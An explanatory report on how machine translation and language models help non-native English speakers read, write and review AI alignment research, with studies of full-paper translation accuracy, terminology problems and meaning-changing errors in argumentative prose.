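# Machine translation and language models as aids for non-native English speakers in AI safety research

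## English in alignment research and the tools that might lower the barrier

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, accidents and security. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, some prove theorems, and many argue in prose about systems that nobody has built yet. They do nearly all of this in English, so a researcher who grew up speaking Russian or Japanese has to read, write and debate in a second language to take part. Since 2023, such researchers have been able to get help from large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, rewrite and translate on instruction. This help might narrow the gap with native speakers or just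 speed everyone up, and most of the measurements of its effect come from other sciences.

### Where the field publishes and argues

The most formal outlets are three peer-reviewed machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper they accepted from 2019 through 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which was still to come.

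Many papers appear on arXiv, a free server where authors post work without peer review, before formal publication or instead of it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) mentions a "widespread practice" in the field of uploading quickly and avoiding review. When arXiv decided to require a full English version of each submission from 11 February 2026, only about 1% of submissions across all its disciplines were in another language, according to Physics Today (2026).

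Much of the argument over basic assumptions takes place on three web forums. LessWrong is a discussion site for reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's software and database but admits only established researchers as full members. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its main concerns. The Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of people who can post there without review at 50 to 100. It directs newcomers to LessWrong, where members and administrators promote good posts and comments to the Alignment Forum.

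These forums matter more to alignment research than blogs do to most sciences. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field, explain in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that some careful conceptual work needs more scrutiny than a blog post receives but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it improves no benchmark score. A companion post on the features and policies of *An Alignment Journal* adds that feedback on preprints and forum posts is very uneven, and that deep expert review often reaches only the most popular work. Forum authors therefore need to attract readers before they can get expert review, and awkward English in the opening paragraph may put some readers off.

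The amount of alignment research in other languages is hard to estimate because surveys of the field mostly cover work available in English. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, analysed 85 papers in full and excluded 13 others because no English version was available. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles were published from 2017 to 2022. That figure covers articles with an English title or abstract and omits those published solely in Chinese.

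Estimates for science as a whole have the same problem. In *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025), research integrity consultant Claudia Taubenheim writes that 98% of scientific publications are in English. A reader commented on the post that this figure reflects two selective indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, and that the estimate for the broader OpenAlex index is 68%.

### Reading, writing, reviewing and talking

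Taking part in the field involves four tasks in English, and a tool that helps with one may do little for another.

Researchers need to keep up with papers, long forum posts and the comment threads beneath them. They also write papers, posts and the short replies in which they settle much of their disagreement. They can read and write in private, at their own pace, and use software as they work.

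Reviewing means judging other people's work and responding to their judgements of one's own. At conferences, researchers write reports and rebuttals to a deadline, and venue rules may bar them from putting the confidential manuscripts into outside software. On the forums, people review work publicly through comments and votes.

Talking is the hardest of the four because nobody can pause a conversation to look up a phrase. Alignment researchers do a lot of it. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, which the safety nonprofit FAR.AI held just before NeurIPS, drew over 300 of them. The EA Forum question *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration* states that many effective altruism conferences and AI safety workshops run primarily in English without routine interpretation.

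*English as a dominant language in the movement*, an essay about activism, not AI safety, describes what presenting in English feels like. Its author, who studied English philology at university and organises a conference, writes that speakers there fear forgetting key words under stress, misunderstanding a question from the audience, or knowing the answer but being unable to put it concisely. The author had not met one speaker free of these fears, and thought they had little to do with how good the person's English was. If that is right, a better tool for preparing slides would not solve most of the problem.

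### The burden before language models

The clearest figures on the extra work of using English predate these tools and come from ecology and conservation biology. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities between June and October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its main comparisons concern researchers with a single English-language paper. Those from countries with moderate English proficiency (Bolivia, Spain, Ukraine) took a median 46.6% more time than native speakers to read a paper in English, and those from countries with low proficiency (Bangladesh, Japan, Nepal) took 90.8% more. Writing a paper took the moderate group 50.6% more time and the low group 29.8% more, so the extra time did not always rise as proficiency fell. Some 38.1% of the moderate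 group and 35.9% of the low group had at some point had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. These are shares of researchers, not rejection rates per paper.

Language seems to account for most of the difference in time. Non-native speakers estimated that the same paper would take them less time in their first language than native speakers estimated for English. Both estimates are self-reported, though, and the one for non-native speakers is hypothetical. The extra writing time disappeared among later-career researchers, but Amano and colleagues suspect this is because the people who could not work as efficiently in English had already left. Extra preparation time for talks persisted at every career stage, at 93.7% for the moderate group and 38.0% for the low group.

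Amano and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other disciplines, and a comparable survey of alignment researchers does not seem to exist. Equations and code change little between languages, which should make a technical machine learning paper easier to read than the survey suggests. A forty-page forum post about what an agent would do if it knew it was in training has no equations or code, so it could be harder. The survey also had no questions about reviewing, so it provides no baseline for that task, even from another discipline.

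### What changed in 2023

Machine translation, the translation of text or speech by software, predates current language models. *Overcoming Language Barriers in Academia* (Steigerwald, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the advantages and limits of the neural systems then available and proposed translation as both a short-term and a long-term remedy for the dominance of one language in science. In the 2021 survey, researchers from all eight countries made relatively little use of machine translation.

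A classic dedicated translation system learns from millions of sentences paired with their translations. To translate a new sentence, its neural network converts each word into a list of numbers that represents the word in context. It then produces the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the source sentence and the words already produced. The user picks the two languages but can control little else.

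A general language model is trained to predict the next piece of text across web pages, books and code in many languages, then trained further to follow instructions. Translation is one of the abilities it acquires. Users can write instructions in their own words, so they can paste in a whole paper for context, ask for "reward hacking" to stay in English, or ask what a puzzling sentence means. However, the model may also shorten, smooth or add to a text unasked. The distinction between translation tools and language models has blurred as translation companies have built language models into their own products.

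After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers could use one tool for work that had previously taken a translation site, a grammar checker and a colleague willing to help, which not everyone had. In the 2021 survey, Japanese respondents tended to pay professional editors, while those from Nepal and Bangladesh had no editing help, paid or unpaid, for most of their papers. In July 2023, Amano and colleagues suggested ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL as free or affordable substitutes, especially for researchers in low-income countries.

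### Correcting, redrafting and translating

"Using AI to write" covers at least three practices, which differ in how much of the final wording comes from the author.

Correcting means fixing the errors in an English draft and leaving the rest alone. The author types "The model learn to hide it's goal from overseer" and gets back "The model learns to hide its goal from the overseer."

In redrafting, a language model rewrites a draft that is already in English. For example, it might change "In long training the model cheats the test more, we saw it in three runs" to "Longer training leads models to exploit the test." The new sentence is more fluent, but it omits the three runs and turns an observation into a general causal claim. A hurried author could easily miss these changes.

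Translation tools start from a draft in another language. For example, they might turn "Das Modell verhält sich nur dann kooperativ, wenn es sich beobachtet glaubt" into "The model behaves cooperatively only when it believes it is being observed." The author provides the thought and its structure, and the tool writes all the English, but the author still needs enough English to check the result.

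*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is an EA Forum post by a native Russian speaker who had spent fifteen years in Russian-language media. According to its opening note, the author used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help with the translation, then reviewed and revised all the arguments.

In practice people mix these three uses. Taubenheim, whose first language is German, recommends drafting in one's own words and then using a model as a "second reader" for grammar, clarity and flow, which is mostly correcting, with some redrafting. For the article in which she gives this advice, she also had one tool produce an outline and another help her formulate her thoughts. That falls outside all three uses, because the model contributes before a draft exists.

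### What would count as levelling

A tool can save non-native speakers a lot of time without levelling, that is, without reducing how long they take relative to native speakers. Suppose a paper takes a native speaker 100 hours to write and a non-native speaker 150. This ratio of 1.5 is close to what Amano and colleagues found for early-career researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency. A tool that saves each of them 10% cuts the times to 90 and 135 hours, but the ratio is still 1.5. If the tool instead saves the native speaker 10 hours and the non-native speaker 40, the times fall to 90 and 110 hours, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

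The ratio can also rise when both authors save time. A tool that saves each author 30 hours cuts their times from 100 and 150 hours to 70 and 120, which leaves the gap at 50 hours but raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7. A study that follows only non-native speakers therefore cannot detect levelling, however large the savings it records. It needs a comparison group of native speakers with access to the same tools.

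The most direct way to check whether these tools help is to measure the hours they save. Another outcome is conference acceptance, but places are limited, so if better English helps every submission equally, reviewers will accept mostly the same people as before. Who gets in changes only if some researchers benefit more than others. The third outcome is whether anyone reads the work and responds to it. This matters more than acceptance on LessWrong or the EA Forum, where a post in flawless English can go up within the hour and get no replies.

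## How language models translate machine learning papers, and how accurately

A researcher who wants to read an English paper in Vietnamese can paste it into a chatbot a few paragraphs at a time. The translated prose is readable, but copying often mangles the equations and tables. To translate a whole paper, software has to take the document apart, translate the text and reassemble it. Each of these steps can introduce errors, and the language model causes only some of them.

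### Taking a paper apart and putting it back together

Translation software first has to extract the text from the file. A PDF records which characters go where on the page but usually not which lines form a paragraph, so the software infers the paragraphs from the layout. If it gets them wrong, a sentence can run from the bottom of a column straight into a footnote. Scanned pages contain only images, so the software has to recognise the letters first. LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most machine learning researchers write their papers, marks formulas, citations and headings with explicit commands. However, readers can't always get the LaTeX files, and many authors define their own shorthand commands, which tools can mishandle. Many journals store articles in XML, which labels each title, paragraph and table and so makes the text easy to extract, but the main machine learning conferences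 publish PDFs.

The next step is to protect text that should not change. A common method replaces each formula and citation with a placeholder and restores the original afterwards, so the model might receive "FORMULA1 exceeds FORMULA2 on every task." If the model returns the two placeholders in the wrong order, the translated paper reports the opposite result. In a table, the model has to translate the headings while leaving the numbers unchanged, often with no surrounding sentence for context. A column headed "Dropout" could contain the setting of a training technique or the number of people who left a study.

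Long papers may have to be translated in pieces. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2026) translated journal articles with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which sometimes cut the translation short when they gave it more than about five paragraphs at once. Newer models may handle longer passages. When a paper is split, the model can translate "alignment" one way in the introduction and another way in the appendix. Two of the 15 researchers who read translations of their own papers for the study noticed inconsistent terms.

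Supplying context with each piece should reduce this problem. Kleidermacher and Zou sent the full original article with each piece, which gets expensive because the articles in their larger test averaged about 26,500 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). They think the surrounding passage alone might work as well. Another option is a glossary that sets one translation for each important term throughout the paper, but a wrong entry causes the same mistake wherever the term appears.

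The model then translates the text, and its errors are hard to spot because the result usually reads well. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had language models check 5,000 translations of real-world text by its previous translation system. The checks found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of the translations and omissions or additions in 21.2%. The team's new system cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. These are the developer's own figures for everyday material, so the rates for research papers could be quite different.

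Finally, the software rebuilds the document. German usually takes more space than English, so a translated paragraph may no longer fit its box. Tamil needs fonts that the original file lacks, and labels inside figures often stay in English. In XML, text can end up under the wrong tag. Kleidermacher and Zou found paragraphs inside figure captions, so they translated tables and figures separately and attached them afterwards. Of the 408 GPT-4o translations they tested, two still had missing text and six had misplaced text.

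The choice of model made a much larger difference. Kleidermacher and Zou had three models each produce 240 translations and checked them for missing equations, tables and formulas. They found omissions in two translations by GPT-4o, 53 by Meta's Llama 3.3 and 168 by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All three models are now about two years old, but it is still worth counting the equations and tables in a newer model's translation before reading it.

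### Tools for reading in two languages

*PDFMathTranslate* (Ouyang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source program that carries out these steps for PDFs. An image-recognition model finds the text blocks, formulas and figures on each page. The program sends only the text to a translation service and redraws the page with the translation in place. Users can choose from at least 23 services, including DeepL and several language models, or run a model on their own computer. The default is Google Translate, so users who don't change the settings get conventional machine translation.

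The program can export a bilingual document containing both the original and the translation. It works on the desktop, in a browser and through a plugin for the reference manager Zotero. Users had downloaded it 222,000 times by June 2025. In the developers' test it took 1.47 seconds per page, or about 45 seconds for a 30-page paper. Immersive Translate, another tool that preserves the layout, took 1.50 seconds per page, although the developers call their program significantly faster than other such tools.

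Ouyang and colleagues show two sample documents but do not measure translation accuracy, which they say depends heavily on the chosen service. The program also depends on its layout detector, and the 2025 version could not read scanned pages. A successor, *BabelDOC* (2026), converts the PDF into an intermediate format that stores the text separately from its position on the page. Translating the text then leaves the layout data unchanged, and developers can replace one component at a time. BabelDOC also translates footnotes, unlike most of the tools its developers compared it with.

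The bilingual export is probably the most useful feature for someone who wants to join the field as well as follow it. Readers can read the argument in their own language and check the English when a sentence seems odd. They also learn the English terms they will need to search for related work or write a comment. Someone who has only read "Belohnungsmodell" may not think to search for "reward model".

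### A quiz in 28 languages

Kleidermacher and Zou ran the most detailed test of full-paper translation. They had GPT-4o translate six published articles into 28 languages each. The articles covered cardiology, archaeology, neurology, quantum optics, drug delivery and materials science. No professional translations existed for comparison, so they measured how much a reader could learn from the machine version.

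For each article, GPT-4o wrote 50 multiple-choice questions and an answer key from the English original. Each question had five possible answers and an "I don't know" option. The questions were then translated too. In a fresh session, GPT-4o answered the translated questions with access to the translated article, but not the original or the key. To rule out answers from memory, Kleidermacher and Zou used only articles for which the model had chosen "I don't know" for every question when it had no text to read.

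The model averaged 95.9% with the translations and 97.3% with the original English article, a difference of about four questions in 300. Swedish had the highest average at 98.0%. Tamil had the lowest at 91.7%, about 17 questions in 300 below English. No single quiz score fell below 84%. In a second test with 24 other articles and ten languages, GPT-4o's translations averaged 95.5%, against 96.8% for the English originals.

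Fifteen scientists also read GPT-4o translations of their own papers in their native languages. Fourteen saw few or no problems in how the translation conveyed the original information, and 13 thought that other speakers of the language would understand the key ideas. However, 13 of the 15 complained of unnatural writing or badly handled technical terms.

Authors know what their papers are supposed to mean, so they are good at spotting wrong statements. That knowledge may also make them worse at spotting unclear ones, because they can fill gaps from memory without noticing. The group included speakers of Korean, French, Hebrew and Vietnamese, but nobody who read Tamil, Telugu or Urdu, three languages with relatively low quiz scores.

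### What a high quiz score can miss

GPT-4o wrote the questions, translated the articles and took the quiz, so it might have interpreted its own phrasing more accurately than another reader would. To check this, Kleidermacher and Zou had Claude 3.7 Sonnet take the quiz instead, and the average score barely changed, to 95.1%. This mostly resolves the concern about the quiz-taker, but GPT-4o still wrote the questions, which may have focused on the kinds of detail it also translates well.

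A bigger problem is that the quiz barely distinguishes between translations. Google Translate scored 95.8%, almost the same as GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 averaged 94.7% in the larger test, less than a percentage point behind GPT-4o, even though 22% of its translations had lost at least one equation, table or formula. A reader trying to reproduce a method would notice a missing equation immediately. When Kleidermacher and Zou left the questions in English, the average for the original six articles rose to 97.2%, almost the score for the untranslated articles. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from translating the questions, and the quiz barely detects whatever damage the articles suffered.

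The quiz may also understate translation errors because the language model taking it knows a lot about cardiology and can often work out what a garbled sentence must have meant. Human readers from outside the field would have less background knowledge to draw on. The test without the article doesn't rule this out. The model was instructed not to guess, so it could choose "I don't know" when it had no text and still know enough to repair a bad translation. The study didn't include deliberately damaged translations, which would have shown how far the score falls when the text is bad.

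Some questions were also faulty. One asked what percentage of patients lost their dissociative symptoms after treatment and offered answers from 15% to 55%. In the article, all patients with these symptoms had lost them, so the model got the question wrong in every language, including English. But the model got only eight of the 300 questions wrong when given the original English text, and removing those eight raised the overall average by two points without changing the pattern across languages.

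Multiple-choice questions about findings also tend to miss changes in how strongly an author makes a claim. Suppose a paper states that a training method "may reduce deception in small models" and the translation drops "may". Someone reading the translation could still correctly answer a question about what the method reduces. In safety research, the missing word could lead readers to trust a system because of a tentative result.

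None of the six articles is a machine learning paper, and the 24 in the larger test came from the natural, health and social sciences. The 15 authors' fields included machine learning, but Kleidermacher and Zou give no separate results for it. The quiz results suggest that a 2024 model could already translate the main facts of a scientific article into many languages, but they can't establish that the translations preserved every qualification and comparison.

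### Terms that researchers would rather keep in English

Five of the 15 authors complained of overtranslation, the translation of technical terms that readers in the field would rather keep in English. GPT-4o translated "gap", as in an energy gap, as the Spanish "brecha", which means a breach. "Salto" would have been better, but many Spanish-speaking physicists say "gap". A Korean reader preferred the English "rigorous coupled-wave analysis" to a literal Korean version.

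Ordinary mistranslation is a different problem, in which the target language has the right term but the model doesn't use it. GPT-4o, for example, translated "edge coupling" into French as "couplage par bord", but specialists say "couplage par la tranche".

Machine learning papers give a model many chances to translate a term that should stay in English or to keep one that should be translated. In German, "gradient descent" has a standard translation, "Gradientenabstieg", but the neural network design called a transformer remains a "Transformer". Translating it as "Transformator" makes the paper seem to be about electrical equipment. There is no general rule for which terms to translate, since usage depends on the language and often on the researcher.

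Kleidermacher and Zou tried to fix overtranslation by showing the model an example. They took a paragraph about two-dimensional materials that GPT-4o had translated into Korean and restored the English terms that the paper's author wanted to keep. They then put the original and the revised translation in the prompt, followed by a new passage, and told the model to leave highly specialised words in English. They used the same Korean example for translations into other languages.

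Five authors who had complained about terms compared two translations of an excerpt from their paper, one that kept some words in English and one that was fully translated. On average, the mixed versions kept 34 English words in excerpts of about 222 words. Three authors preferred the mixed version and two the full translation. Speakers of Korean, which has many English loanwords, tended to want more English than speakers of French. One participant suggested giving the translated term with the English in brackets, which seems best for newcomers to a field, who need to learn both.

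Five people are too few to show which version most readers would prefer. The prompt also combined an example with an explicit instruction, so the comparison doesn't show whether the example added anything. For a reader with firm preferences, a short list of terms to leave untranslated may work just as well.

Someone still has to compile that list of terms. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared task on terminology, in which teams translate the same texts and organisers compare the results. In the 2025 round, a correct glossary improved both the terms and the overall translation, and it helped more than a list of random words. The 2026 findings are subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. This matches the trouble with "gap", which looks like an everyday word but has a technical meaning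 in physics.

### Results from the WMT general task

WMT's general task compares far more systems than Kleidermacher and Zou did and relies on human judges. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, using difficult source texts where they had enough material to choose from. Professional annotators marked translation errors for half of the 30 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. The human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

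Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, points out that conventional engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. Dranch co-wrote the findings and works for a translation technology company. If this advantage carries over to scientific articles, the near-tie between Google Translate and GPT-4o in the quiz is due more to the quiz than to the two systems being equally good. The advantage would also be a good reason to change PDFMathTranslate's default setting.

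It is uncertain whether these results carry over to machine learning papers. The general task began as a news translation task (WMT, 2026), and the 2025 texts included news, fiction, social media posts and speech transcripts but no research papers. Kocmi and colleagues chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. In additional tests, even the best systems still struggled with specialised terminology. Every source text was in English, Czech or Japanese, and none was translated into English. The results are therefore relevant to reading English papers in another language, but they provide little evidence about translation into English, which authors need if they draft in their own language. arXiv accepts automated English translations from these authors.

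Automatic scores need particular caution. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair in 2025, but human annotators placed it considerably lower. Developers now often use language models as judges instead of the older scoring programs. Cohere's researchers did so in *North Small Translate* (2026) because the older programs no longer tracked human judgement well. They also describe an earlier, widely used WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and the 2026 set as significantly harder.

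Language models that judge translations may be biased. Ahrii Kim, Chanjun Park and Seong-heum Kim built one such judge, and in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) they discuss why it rated machine translations that people had edited higher than translations that people wrote from scratch. The edited translations may be more polished. The judge may also give lower ratings to translations that depart from the structure of the original sentence, although good translators often change that structure.

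Better evidence on translating research papers may take a while. Castilho, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAIL*, describe a European project to build and test translation systems for scholarly texts, including a way for authors and reviewers to work in different languages. The project started in May 2026, will run until April 2029 and has no results yet.

### How much the language matters

A low-resource language has little text available for training models, so translations into it tend to be worse. In the quiz the difference was small, and the newest large systems have reduced it further on general text. Tencent's team scored a range of systems on translation in both directions between English and 31 languages from its main test set, and between English and 64 additional lower-resource languages. It also tested translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and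 Cantonese. Each score is out of 100 and is the average from two model judges that compared the output with a reference translation. "Thinking" means the model worked through intermediate steps before answering.

| System | English and 31 main languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (thinking) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (thinking) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
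| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemma4-31B (thinking) | 94.9 | 90.5 | 73.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B (thinking) | 89.1 | 69.8 | 32.8 |

The strongest models translate into lower-resource languages, which have less training text, almost as well as into other languages. The smaller of the two Gemma models, which are open models from Google, scores 19 points lower on the lower-resource languages. Someone who runs a small model at home, to save money or keep a draft private, may therefore get a decent translation into Spanish but a poor one into a lower-resource language. Access to the best systems matters most for speakers of those languages.

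The scores for the hardest languages are also the least certain. A separate model judge gave GPT-6.1-Sol 71.8 on the Mandarin pairs, 20 points below its score in the table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges whose scores are in the table, and its own thinking version ranked first overall there. The separate judge ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first overall. Tencent also left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami out of its results on the 2026 WMT test set.

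People do not agree closely on quality either. When ten professional annotators scored the same translations between Chinese and English for Tencent, their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Researchers shouldn't choose between leading systems based on a difference of one or two points.

### One claim in German

Tencent's abstract contains a comparison of a kind found in most machine learning papers. The team credits its model Hy-MT3-30B-A3B with "the best overall performance among all evaluated models in non-thinking mode". A good German version of the claim would be:

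"Unter allen im Non-Thinking-Modus evaluierten Modellen erzielt Hy-MT3-30B-A3B die beste Gesamtleistung."

This wording limits the comparison to models that ran in non-thinking mode and keeps the setting's English name. "Im nicht denkenden Modus" would be an overtranslation, since a German reader might not recognise it as a setting.

A model could just as easily produce this:

"Im Non-Thinking-Modus erzielt Hy-MT3-30B-A3B die beste Gesamtleistung unter allen evaluierten Modellen."

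The German is flawless and nothing is missing, but the sentence now suggests that Tencent's model beat every other model in the evaluation, including those in thinking mode. This is false, because the model averaged 88.5 across the general translation tests, while GPT-6.1-Sol reached 92.1 in thinking mode. The English wording also allows this reading, but the rest of the original sentence rules it out, because there the team claims only to approach the strongest thinking models.

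A third version might begin "Unter allen Modellen" and drop the restriction. Readers of any of the three versions could correctly answer a quiz question about which model performed best. A reader with the bilingual version open can catch the difference by checking what each comparison includes and under what conditions it holds. That takes a few seconds per claim if there is a results table to check against, and longer in an argumentative essay without one.

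## Translating dense philosophical argument

Readers of an experimental paper can check a doubtful claim against the results table, but many alignment essays contain no table, formula or experiment. Their authors argue about how hypothetical AI systems would behave, and an argument can depend on one word such as "would", "every" or "unless". If a translation changes that word, readers may find nothing else on the page that contradicts the mistake.

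Fluent prose makes errors of meaning harder to catch. *When Abel Kills Cain* (2024), a French essay, compares machine and human translations of the Bible story. It reports that machine translations had much better syntax than a few years earlier but still got many meanings wrong, including the swap of killer and victim in the essay's title. Some passages looked so much like real French that it was hard to accept how little they had to do with the original.

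### Errors that change an argument

Modal verbs are a weak point in translation. "Such a system would resist shutdown" describes what follows if someone builds the system, while "will resist" suggests that someone will. In French, "résisterait" and "résistera" differ by only two letters. French journalists also use "résisterait" for unconfirmed reports, so some readers could take even a correct translation to mean "reportedly resists". *A Semi-Automatic Framework to Discover Epistemic Modalities in Scientific Articles* (2008) explains that the English "must" can express a duty or a conclusion. "The model must have a goal" could therefore be a design requirement or an inference from the model's behaviour, and some languages force the translator to choose between them.

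*Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) tested eleven systems on German sentences with modal verbs. On average, they translated 93.5% correctly in the simple past but only 23.2% in the past perfect. All eleven predate today's language models, which should do much better. But they can still change the force of a suggestion. According to *Evaluative Voice and Interpersonal Shifts in ChatGPT-Translated Feedback for EFL Writing*, ChatGPT's Arabic translations of feedback for learners of English were more distant and more directive than the originals.

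Translation can drop a negation or attach it to the wrong part of the sentence. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a translated set of exam questions that developers use to test language models. One question about moral judgements offered the answers "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong". In Slovenian, both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno". Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" cause similar errors. In Mandarin, "bù dōu" means "not all" and "dōu bù" means "none". Swapping the two syllables could turn "not all hidden goals survive safety training" into the much more reassuring claim that "no hidden goals survive safety training".

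Alignment authors often put one condition inside another: "If a model would deceive its developers if it could get away with it, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence." The inner condition describes a disposition, which a model may have without ever having deceived anyone. A translation that simplifies it to "if a model deceives its developers and gets away with it" describes an event. A reader could then object that nobody has seen this happen, but that doesn't address the original claim. Yao and Fan, in *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, found a trend towards simpler syntax in English translations of Chinese political, literary and academic texts. They measured the variety of words and word classes, so their results can't show how many conditions the translations lost.

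Words for degrees of confidence are vague even in the original language. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% probability, with an average of 42%, according to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Translating such a word with its dictionary equivalent can therefore substantially change how confident a claim sounds. Hedging habits differ too. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* (2025) found that native Mandarin speakers prefer author-oriented hedges in academic speech, while native English speakers prefer audience-oriented ones. A faithful translation may keep a hedge that its readers don't recognise as one.

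Other errors come from everyday words that have a special meaning in AI safety. "Scheming" usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later, but the German "Intrigen" suggests office politics. "AI control" covers measures meant to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. The French "contrôle" often means an inspection, so a French reader may expect an essay about audits.

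Inconsistent terms are as much of a risk in a long essay as in a paper translated in pieces. One Danish translation of a law question in the exam set described a piece of land first as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as much. Models that reason before they answer may do better. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows DeepSeek R1 keeping the terms of a scientific abstract consistent in Chinese, but only in one short example. A translation can also merge two terms into one. Alignment researchers distinguish the objective that developers train a model on from the goal the model ends up with, but the German word "Ziel" can mean either.

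Irony and insider references are the hardest to check because the words may be translated correctly. "Surely the developers will notice in time" is sarcastic in many forum comments, but a reader of the German translation might quote it as reassurance. "Sharp left turn" refers to a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. A model could mistranslate the phrase into German as "Linksruck", a swing to the political left.

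### One sentence in full

In March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers. He begins one sentence with "If somebody builds a too-powerful AI, under present conditions, I expect that" and goes on to predict that all humans and all other life on Earth will die shortly afterwards.

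The prediction depends on someone building such a system, and on their doing so under present conditions. "I expect" presents it as Yudkowsky's own forecast. A faithful German version would be:

"Falls jemand unter den gegenwärtigen Bedingungen eine zu mächtige KI baut, rechne ich damit, dass kurz darauf jeder einzelne Mensch und alles biologische Leben auf der Erde stirbt."

A plausible faulty version reads more smoothly:

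"Wenn jemand eine zu mächtige KI baut, werden nach heutigem Stand kurz darauf alle Menschen und alles biologische Leben auf der Erde sterben."

Germans mostly use "nach heutigem Stand" to mean "according to current information", for example when they say that a concert is still going ahead. In the translation, the phrase therefore comments on how much people know instead of limiting the circumstances in which building the system is fatal. The translation also omits "I expect", and its "wenn" can mean either "if" or "when", which makes it less clear whether anyone will build the system.

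Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new scientific insight. A reader of the English can therefore reason as follows:

1. Building a too-powerful AI under present conditions would kill everyone.
2. With enough time, researchers might change those conditions.
3. A long halt might therefore make it possible to build such a system and survive.

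In the faulty German translation, the first premise covers any AI that is too powerful, whenever and however someone builds it. The third step no longer follows, because a halt would only postpone the deaths. Readers might conclude that Yudkowsky considers safety research pointless.

Without "I expect", the German sounds like a summary of current research, so a critic could try to refute it by citing researchers who think the danger is much smaller. The English sentence is compatible with their disagreement, so a critic would have to explain why Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong.

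### Evidence from ancient texts, academic prose and novels

Two 2026 studies of ancient texts come fairly close to testing how well models translate this kind of writing, because they looked mainly for changes in meaning. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on texts by the Greek physician Galen. Each model translated into English ten paragraphs from *On Mixtures*, which applies philosophical reasoning to medicine, and ten from a collection of drug recipes. At least two experts marked the errors in every translation and resolved any disagreements.

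The translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 out of 100, but a translation can score well despite a critical error, and one such error may be enough to ruin a philosophical text. Each critical error lowers the score by 25 points per 100 words, which is about 8 points in a 300-word translation, so an otherwise perfect text of that length would still score about 92. Three of the 30 translations contained a critical error and still reached the pass mark of 87.

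Experts found 170 errors in the 30 translations, most of them minor. They classed 44 as mistranslations, 26 as overly vague wording and four as omissions. In 14 cases a model used a term inconsistently. The classification has no category for modal verbs, negation or conditionals, so it can't show how often the errors described above occur.

Two complete English translations of *On Mixtures* already existed, and the models may have seen them in training. The drug recipes had never appeared in English, and their translations averaged only 79.9. Two recipe passages full of rare terms accounted for most of the gap between the recipes and *On Mixtures*, and without them the recipe average rose to 91.4. Memorised translations are therefore unlikely to explain all of the models' success. The rarity of the terms predicted failure very closely, so models may also mistranslate newly coined alignment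 terms, although the researchers who coin them usually define them.

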